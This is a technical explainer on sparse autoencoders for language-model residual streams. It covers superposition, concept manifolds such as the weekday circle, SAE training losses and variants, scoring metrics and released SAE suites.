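# Sparse Autoencoders on Transformer Residual Streams: Mapping Representational Manifolds and Testing Generalisation

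## Activations, directions and manifolds inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The method developed from sparse coding, which vision scientists applied to natural images in the 1990s. It is now a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. Researchers were using SAEs on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

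Researchers still disagree about two aspects of SAEs. The directions in the dictionary are straight, but some of what a model represents appears to lie on curves. Researchers also train the dictionary on one body of text, so it is unclear how well it describes the model on other kinds of text. Both disputes depend on what the activity inside a language model looks like.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

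A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. Most language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of blocks, also called layers. Each block has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last block, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

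Neither part of a block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector for a token after block $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector from the table and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP in block $k$. This running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open-weight model behind most of the experiments below, an activation consists of 4,096 numbers.

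The description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and it explains why interpretability researchers usually look at the residual stream first. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. If a late block uses something an early block computed, the result must be in the stream between them, at the same token or an earlier one. The activations of every token at one layer therefore contain everything the later layers have to work with.

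A single MLP, however, typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that, at the midpoint of a 50-layer model, the blocks below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results. Rotating every vector in the stream and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the architecture doesn't make any individual coordinate more meaningful than any other direction. Researchers therefore have to search for the meaningful directions, if there are any.

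### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the reason to expect such directions. It holds that a model encodes concepts as directions that add together in an activation:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. The best-known illustration predates transformers: in older word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". If the hypothesis holds for a concept, a dot product with $v_i$ gives an estimate of the concept's strength, and adding a multiple of $v_i$ to the activation should push the model's output towards the concept. Researchers call this second operation steering.

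The idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions took its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which also gave an argument for it. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in a single step if it lies along a direction, but generally cannot if the encoding is nonlinear.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that all concepts are directions, has counterexamples. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including a recurrent network that stored a token's position in concentric shells, and transformers that represented weekdays as circles and the numbers in an addition as spirals. The weak version says only that some concepts are directions, which is hard to test because finding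 a concept that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it.

Lee and colleagues propose to make the claim testable by tying it to one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset. They also distinguish whether a linear readout can recover the concept from whether the model uses it in producing its output. Their most instructive case is a small transformer that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained with labels on raw activations, told black discs from white ones poorly, with 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers changed only the definition of the concept, training the probes to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and calls the hypothesis a family of hypotheses, whose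 members differ in which representations they treat as the same.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than that. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for those concepts overlap.

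To see the effect of the overlap, suppose the concepts "French", "legal" and "angry" are represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The table gives the activation for each of four texts and its dot product with each direction.

| Concepts present, with strength | Activation | French | Legal | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
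| French 1, legal 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| French 2, legal 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| French 1, legal 1, angry 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, the readings are exact once a filter sets the negative ones to zero. When two are present at equal strength, each reading is half its true value. If "French" is twice as strong as "legal", the reading for "legal" is zero, and a text with all three concepts at equal strength produces the same activation as a text with none. The arrangement therefore causes little error if concepts seldom occur together, but the error grows as more of them do.

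In the third row, only the correct combination of at most two concepts, with positive strengths, adds up to (1.5, 0.87). The activation therefore still contains the information about "legal". A procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation would find it, but a plain dot product misses it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) quantifies a gap of this kind between linear and non-linear decoding. Even with linear decoding, the number of concepts a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

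Elhage, Hume and colleagues saw superposition arise in small networks trained to represent five artificial concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses a similar toy model with equally important concepts, describes a middle phase in which the network overlaps some concepts but still leaves others out.

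Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. The survey adds that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so an interpretable SAE dictionary does not prove that the model uses superposition.

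### A circle of weekdays

The days of the week fit better on a circle than along a single direction. On a line running from Monday to Sunday, those two days are the farthest apart, even though they are adjacent in the week. Placing day number $d$ at the point $(\cos 2\pi d/7, \sin 2\pi d/7)$ puts every day between the days before and after it. A single number, the angle, specifies a position on the circle, but the circle itself spans two dimensions.

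The circle is a simple manifold, a curved, low-dimensional set on which the activations for a concept appear to lie. Manifolds are awkward for a dictionary of straight directions because a position on the circle needs only one coordinate, while the circle itself spans two dimensions of flat space. An SAE might use one small group of directions for the whole circle (capture) or separate directions for separate stretches of it (tiling).

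In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) turn this picture into a general model of activations. Each activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds. The manifolds can be curved, but if they are all straight rays from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The model also allows superposition, which occurs when the flat spaces containing the manifolds have more dimensions in total than the activation.

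They present this as a case they can treat rigorously and don't claim that real networks satisfy it. In a footnote, they describe the term "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope". In mathematics, a manifold must meet strict smoothness requirements, and whether activations meet them is an open problem. The experiments do show curved, low-dimensional structure.

### Evidence that the shapes exist and matter

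To look for such structure, Bhalla and colleagues wrote sentence templates in which mainly one quantity varies, ran them through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the last token's activation at layer 19. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, so that 4,096-dimensional data can be plotted in two or three dimensions.

| Concept | Template | Prompts | Shape | Output words tracked under steering |
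|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | "It's {time} on {day}" | 420 | circle | the seven day names |
| Temperature | "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | line | from "freezing" to "burning" |
| Age | "They are {age} years old." | 99 | line | "young", "middle", "old", "elderly" |
| Colour | "The hex code {code} is for the color" | about 900 | paraboloid (a bowl), with hue running round it | seven colour names |

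In all four cases, nearby points had similar meanings. The plots alone are easy to overinterpret, because the templates hold nearly everything constant except one quantity, and the leading components were bound to reflect it. The shape is the informative part, because the points could have scattered without a clear shape.

The steering experiment tests whether the shape is related to the model's behaviour. For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues divided the range of values into five to ten bins, computed the centre of the activations in each bin, and marked evenly spaced points on the straight segments between neighbouring centres. They then took one base prompt from near the middle of the range. For each marked point, they added the point's displacement from the overall mean to the prompt's layer-19 activation, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the probabilities of the words in the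 last column. The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order as the intervention moved along the path. This is causal evidence, which PCA cannot provide. But a smooth response along a path through neighbouring centres does not show that the curve is a better guide than a straight line.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made that comparison in the same model at layer 28. They asked the model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they steered from one day to another along the curve, probability moved through the days in between, in order. When they steered along a straight line between the same end points, it jumped between days that are not adjacent. They also compared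 distances between activations with distances between the model's output distributions. For weekdays, the correlation was 0.99 when they measured activation distances along the curve and 0.89 when they measured them in a straight line. For ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36, so the curve for age bends considerably at that layer, even though age runs from low to high and might be expected to lie along a single direction. The two studies share many of their authors, and Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) presents both, so they are not fully independent.

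The most serious challenge concerns the points between the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, accept that the weekday circle exists but question whether a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday has any meaning in the model. They steered around the circle at layer 2 instead of layer 28, which leaves many more layers to process the change. The output barely changed near each day, then changed quickly between one day and the next. At layer 28 they too saw a smoother response, which they attribute to how few layers remain before the output.

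Gupta and colleagues then looked for something that might fill the gaps between neighbouring days on the circle. They tried time of day because Engels and colleagues, who had found circular features by clustering an SAE's dictionary, had reported that "early" and "late" shift a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps either, because activations stayed near one day or the other and moved towards the centre of the circle. Weekday activations from ordinary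 web text looked widely scattered at first, but seven separate clusters remained once the researchers had subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven days alike.

The circular order of weekdays is well supported, but the continuous ring is doubtful. Weekdays may be the least favourable case for finding a continuous ring, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues did not test colour or other concepts whose values shade into each other, and they caution that much of the step pattern comes from the names of the days as output tokens. Bhalla and colleagues did see smooth shifts, but they steered at layer 19, well past the early layers where the steps appeared, and nobody has yet repeated their temperature, age and colour experiments from layer 2.

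### What "out of distribution" can mean

A point halfway between two days may be an activation that the model never produces on real text. The general term for such data is out of distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training data. The term is vague unless one specifies how the distributions differ and which model's training data is meant.

The kinds of difference that matter for SAEs are these:

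- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change while the rule that connects inputs to labels stays the same. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews meets reviews of kitchen appliances. "Positive" and "negative" mean what they did before, but the vocabulary is new.
- **Semantic shift.** Classes turn up that were absent from training. A classifier that knows sport and politics receives an article on chemistry, for which no answer it can give is right, and the sensible response is to flag the article as unfamiliar.
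- **Compositional shift.** Every concept is familiar and the combination is new. The training data contain angry letters in English and legal texts in French, but no angry letter in French.

Superposition can make compositional shift harder to handle. In the two-dimensional example above, a readout that is perfect for one concept at a time can miss a concept when a second one is also present. A method that has learned each concept's direction may therefore still fail on new combinations, even if every combination is a sum of those directions.

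Three sets of training data are relevant here. The model is pretrained on text. The SAE is trained on activations that the model produced on some corpus, often a much smaller one. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, used activations from 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public text collection. A classifier built on top has its own labelled examples, perhaps a few thousand. An input can be typical of one of these datasets and unusual for another. Japanese text may be common in the model's pretraining data, yet produce activations quite unlike any in the training set of an SAE trained only on English. Appliance reviews may be common in the training data of both the model and the SAE but absent from the classifier's. Steering can even produce an activation unlike those the SAE was trained on from a sentence typical of all three datasets. When an SAE reconstructs an activation badly, the cause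 may therefore be the choice of corpus for the SAE, even if the model's pretraining data covered similar inputs well.

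## How a sparse autoencoder is built, trained and scored

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a corpus with its weights frozen and record every token's activation vector at one layer, so each SAE is specific to one layer of one model. They then shuffle the vectors so that each training batch mixes tokens from many texts. The SAE receives only these vectors, so its only information about the words or neighbouring tokens is what the model has already encoded in each vector.

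### Encoding, decoding and the loss

The simplest design has an encoder and a decoder, each with a single matrix of weights. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, write it as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz,$$

where $x$ is the activation. The encoder matrix $W$ has one row per feature. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each row, adds that feature's bias from $b$, and sets negative results to zero, an operation known as ReLU. The result, $z$, is the code. The decoder multiplies each atom (a column of $D$) by the strength of its feature and adds up the products to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Many versions also add a constant vector, so that the atoms only have to describe how an activation differs from the average one.

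Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to minimise the average, over all training activations, of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the code multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Because no feature strength is negative, the L1 norm is the sum of the feature strengths. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. Penalising the number of active features would target sparsity more directly, but small changes to the weights usually leave that number unchanged, so its gradient is usually zero and gradient descent can't reduce it.

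This loss does not measure what an activation means or how the model later uses it. Researchers hope that a sparse description of the activation will also capture the model's concepts.

The L1 term works only if the atoms have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could halve every feature strength and double every atom's length, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the code sparser. Researchers therefore rescale the atoms to length 1 after each training step.

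The dictionary has more atoms than the activation has dimensions because, under superposition, the activation represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and each concept should have its own atom. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives 16, 32 and 64 atoms per dimension as typical. With this many atoms, infinitely many weighted sums generally produce the same activation, and the sparsity penalty has to select among them.

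### A worked example

This example uses a two-dimensional activation $x = (3, 1)$ and a dictionary of three atoms. The encoder rows equal the atoms to keep the arithmetic simple. Real SAEs often start training this way, but the two sets of weights then diverge.

| Feature | Atom | Dot product with $x$ | Bias | Strength after ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | (2.5, 0) |
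| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | −1.8 | 0.8 | (0.48, 0.64) |

The code is (2.5, 0, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (2.98, 0.64). The squared error is 0.02² + 0.36² = 0.13. The strengths sum to 3.3, so with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.33 and the loss is 0.46.

Dropping feature 3 and keeping only the strongest feature changes the reconstruction to (2.5, 0) and raises the error by 1.12 to 1.25, almost ten times its previous value. It also reduces the penalty by 0.8$\lambda$, so it would lower the loss only if $\lambda$ were above 1.4.

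Two other codes, (3, 1, 0) and (2.25, 0, 1.25), reconstruct this activation exactly with two active features each. Their strengths sum to 4 and 3.5, so the L1 penalty gives them different losses, 0.40 and 0.35, even though they are equally sparse. Both losses are lower than the encoder's 0.46 because the encoder applies the same fixed weights to every input instead of searching for the best code for this one.

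### From image patches to GPT-4

The sparse coding behind SAEs goes back to 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary for small patches of nature photographs by minimising reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The learned atoms were short oriented edges, similar to the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. They solved an optimisation problem for every patch. An SAE replaces that step with a single pass through its encoder.

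Two groups brought the approach to language models in 2023: Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Both used ReLU encoders with an L1 penalty on small transformers. The interpretable features they found included ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

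Work in 2024 focused largely on scale. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, but only 12 million were alive. A feature is dead if it has stopped activating, which in practice means it has not activated on 10 million tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of features died when they did nothing to prevent it. To keep features alive, they started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a small extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With both changes, only 7% of features were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

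Gao and colleagues also found that reconstruction error fell predictably as they enlarged the dictionary, though larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. To their surprise, their formula fitted the data much better when it included a constant for error that no increase in dictionary size would remove. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, or structure other than sparse sums of directions.

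### Five ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty has a side effect that motivated most later designs. Suppose that a single feature with a unit-length atom has to reconstruct an activation of length $a$ along that atom. With strength $f$, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at

$$f = a - \lambda/2 .$$

Even when a perfect reconstruction is possible, the feature strength that minimises the loss is too small by $\lambda/2$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this shrinkage with $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, where the SAE outputs one half. Rescaling the strengths after training only partly corrects the problem, because the penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. The paper's Gated SAE uses one part of the encoder to select which features are active and another to estimate their strengths,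 and applies the penalty only to the first. It needed about half as many active features as the L1 design for a comparable reconstruction.

The designs now in common use differ in how they limit the active features.

| Variant | How it enforces sparsity | Active features per input |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths to the loss | Varies; $\lambda$ controls the average indirectly |
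| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero | $k$ |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the $n \times k$ largest values in a batch of $n$ activations | Varies, with an average of $k$ in training |
| JumpReLU | Gives each feature a learned threshold and adds $\lambda$ times the number of active features to the loss | Varies; $\lambda$ controls the average indirectly |
| Matryoshka | Borrows one of the rules above, often BatchTopK, and makes nested parts of the dictionary reconstruct the input | Depends on the rule |

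**TopK.** Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. The encoder keeps only the $k$ largest values, and the main loss is the reconstruction error alone, so nothing pushes the strengths towards zero. The researcher sets the sparsity exactly by choosing $k$, but has to pick a good value. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known directions. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with $k$ = 20 and 23.4% with $k$ = 50.

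**BatchTopK.** With a fixed $k$, TopK also keeps as many features for a simple activation as for a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping an average of $k$ features per activation. Suppose a batch holds the activation from the worked example and a second one, (1, 0), whose code is (0.5, 0, 0). With $k$ = 1, TopK keeps one feature for each, and the total error is 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.50. BatchTopK keeps the two largest values in the batch, 2.5 and 0.8, which both belong to the first activation. The total error falls to 0.13 + 1 = 1.13, although the second activation's code is now all zeros.

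After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so the code for one input doesn't depend on which others are processed with it. The number of active features per input ranged from one to more than 80. The inputs with very few were mostly the start-of-text marker, which carries little information.

**JumpReLU.** A ReLU encoder needs negative biases to keep a feature at zero when its dot product is positive only because atoms overlap. These biases also lower a feature's strength when it is present, so feature 1 in the worked example drops from 3 to 2.5. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaces ReLU with a function that outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. With no biases and a threshold of 2.8 on every feature, the code for (3, 1) would be (3, 0, 0), and the error would be 1, compared with 1.25 when feature 1 is kept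 at 2.5.

The difficulty is in learning the thresholds. For almost any single activation, moving a threshold slightly changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many activations does change, because a few of them lie right at the threshold:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

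Here $\theta_i$ is the threshold of feature $i$, $\pi_i$ is the encoder's value before thresholding, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how many activations are close to the threshold. $I_i$ is the reconstruction error that switching the feature off would add. The threshold settles where a barely active feature reduces the error by $\lambda$ on average. During training, the method estimates this gradient from the activations in a narrow window around the threshold.

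**Matryoshka.** As a dictionary grows, a general feature often breaks up into several narrow ones, a problem known as feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses it by choosing dictionary sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and training the first $m_1$ features to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which combines the design with BatchTopK, writes the main part of the loss as

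$$\sum_j \lVert x - (D_{1:m_j}\, z_{1:m_j} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder's constant vector. In the worked example, which has no such vector, sizes of one and three give a loss of 1.25 + 0.13 = 1.38. The first atoms count in every term, which encourages them to be general. Matryoshka SAEs come out best or nearly best on several benchmark tasks, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), but the nesting does not guarantee that two training runs find the same features.

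No variant is best on every measure. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs and better than Gated ones. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, however, BatchTopK's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU's only at the sparsest setting, $k$ = 16.

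In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) return to using the same atoms for encoding and decoding, as in the worked example, but first pass the activation through a learned linear transformation. Their SAE beat existing ones on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but only marginally on a second benchmark.

### Scoring an SAE

**L0** is the number of features active on a token, usually reported as an average over many tokens. In the worked example it is 2. L0 means little without a measure of reconstruction accuracy, and even together the two are not enough to judge a dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary, with an atom in every possible direction, could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature and still reveal nothing about the model.

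**Explained variance** is the most common measure of accuracy:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the mean scores 0. Some papers report the remainder, the fraction of variance unexplained.

This score can be badly misleading for a residual stream. Many models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first one. These can put nearly all the variance along one direction. If that direction holds 99.9% of the variance, an SAE that reproduces only that direction scores 0.999. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside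 the dominant direction. In general, if the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, the fraction of variance left unexplained outside that direction is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the reported unexplained fraction.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the Qwen model, this reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% with the same number of active features.

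One reason to keep the L1 penalty is that it can make an SAE's most important features more reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared when they retrained from a different random start. Across eight models, 95–100% of them reappeared with L1 SAEs, compared with 5.5–90% with TopK. The TopK figure was lowest where one direction dominated. TopK's loss is the same for all exact reconstructions of that direction within its limit on active features, just as it would be for (3, 1, 0) and (2.25, 0, 1.25) in the worked example, so each run can settle on a different one. An L1 penalty breaks the tie. When Delisle and Tan added one to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of top features that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

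**Added loss** measures what the reconstruction error costs the model. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the later layers run, and record how much the model's next-token loss increases. A related score, loss recovered, compares the increase with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}} .$$

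Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. The 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. Yet Gao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The second figure is more informative, since it implies that a small reconstruction error can contain much of what separates a strong model from a weaker one.

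**Automated descriptions** are the usual way to find out what a feature responds to, because a dictionary has too many features for people to read through. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small model, and collected the 16 passages that activated each SAE feature most strongly. They marked the activating tokens in these passages and had GPT5-mini write short descriptions for 36,864 features of an SAE on the model's MLPs. One description was for the word "click" and similar commands in software instructions.

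A second step scores each description by testing its predictions. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) show a language model the description and a shuffled set of passages, and ask it to pick out the ones on which the feature fires. The scores depend on which errors the test penalises. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well on an earlier test because it covered every case in which the feature fired, even though it also covered many in which the feature didn't fire.

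The scores also depend on which model writes the descriptions. Delisle and Tan scored the 100 most important features of an SAE on Pythia-1.4B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model tested them, and 0.669 when the Mistral model wrote them and the Qwen model tested them.

McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that partly random SAEs can score almost as well as fully trained ones.

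### Sizes, training data and open suites

Training an SAE of moderate size takes little compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs, with 73,728 features for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, in about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Training SAEs for every layer of several models takes much more compute, so many researchers use suites of SAEs that companies have released.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) was the first large suite of SAEs, for the Gemma 2 models. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that its standard SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have about 16,000 features, with 59 to 141 active on average, depending on the layer. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The newer suite uses JumpReLU with a modified penalty that is lowest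 at a chosen L0, so researchers can target a particular sparsity. A further penalty, on features that fire very often, left no feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

Alibaba's Qwen team followed in May 2026 with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The team excluded activations with extremely large norms from the training data, a choice that affects the scores. On unfiltered text, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the total unexplained fraction. After they removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme norms, the two fractions were nearly equal.

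| Model | Features | Sparsity rule | Training text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 variant with 25 million parameters | 4,096 (8 per dimension) | L1 | 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a set of simple generated stories | Suresh and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 65,536 (16 per dimension) | L1 | LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations | Suresh and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73,728 (32 per dimension) | several, with 80 to 320 active | 500 million tokens of OpenWebText | Korznikov and colleagues |
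| Gemma 3, five sizes | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU, aiming for 10 to 150 active | text like Gemma 3's pretraining data | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, seven models | 32,000 to 128,000 (16 to 64 per dimension) | TopK, 50 or 100 active | in-house pretraining data | *Qwen-Scope* |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | TopK | 40 billion tokens | Gao and colleagues |

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the Llama SAE in the table. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues continued training the SAEs on the models' replies to real user prompts.

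Out-of-distribution text is easiest to identify for the small GPT-2 variant, because the model and its SAEs were trained on the same 650 million tokens, and Suresh and colleagues could be fairly sure that those tokens contained no typing errors. For Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, the pretraining data are private, so outside researchers cannot directly check whether a given text resembles what the SAEs were trained on.

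## The representation space that the learned features define

An SAE's decoder adds atoms together, each scaled by a non-negative strength from the encoder. The possible reconstructions for a given set of active features therefore form a cone. One active feature gives a ray from the origin, and two give a flat wedge between two rays. If the decoder also adds a constant vector, the tip of every cone moves from the origin to that vector.

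### Cones and patches

The three atoms of the earlier worked example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), point in directions 0, 90 and 53 degrees from the horizontal:

```
   atom 2 (90°)
     |          atom 3 (53°)
     |  2 and 3  /
     |         /
     |       /
     |     /      1 and 3
     |   /
     | /
     +------------------- atom 1 (0°)
```

With the same biases as before (−0.5, −1 and −1.8), each feature is active on one side of a straight line in the plane. The three lines divide the plane into seven regions, each with a different set of active features.

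| Active features | Example activation | Reconstruction | Cone of possible reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | the origin |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0) | ray at 0° |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | ray at 90° |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1.2) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0° to 90° |
| 1 and 3 | (3, 1) | (2.98, 0.64) | 0° to 53° |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 3) | (0.36, 2.48) | 53° to 90° |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (3, 3) | (3.94, 3.92) | 0° to 90° |

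Feature 3 never fires alone, because any activation that reaches its threshold also switches on one of the others. In the last row, the reconstruction overshoots because the atoms overlap and the encoder counts part of the activation more than once. An activation such as (−2, −2) switches on no features, so its reconstruction is the origin.

Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, describe this patchwork for SAEs of any size. Inside the region where the set $S$ of features is active, the whole SAE reduces to one matrix multiplication plus a constant:

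$$\hat{x} = D_S (W_S x + b_S) + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where the subscript $S$ keeps only the weights of the active features. Each region is convex with flat sides. With $d$ features, there can be up to $2^d$ regions for ReLU and JumpReLU, and up to $\binom{d}{k}$ for TopK. As an activation crosses from one region to the next, a ReLU SAE's reconstruction changes continuously, but a JumpReLU or TopK reconstruction can jump.

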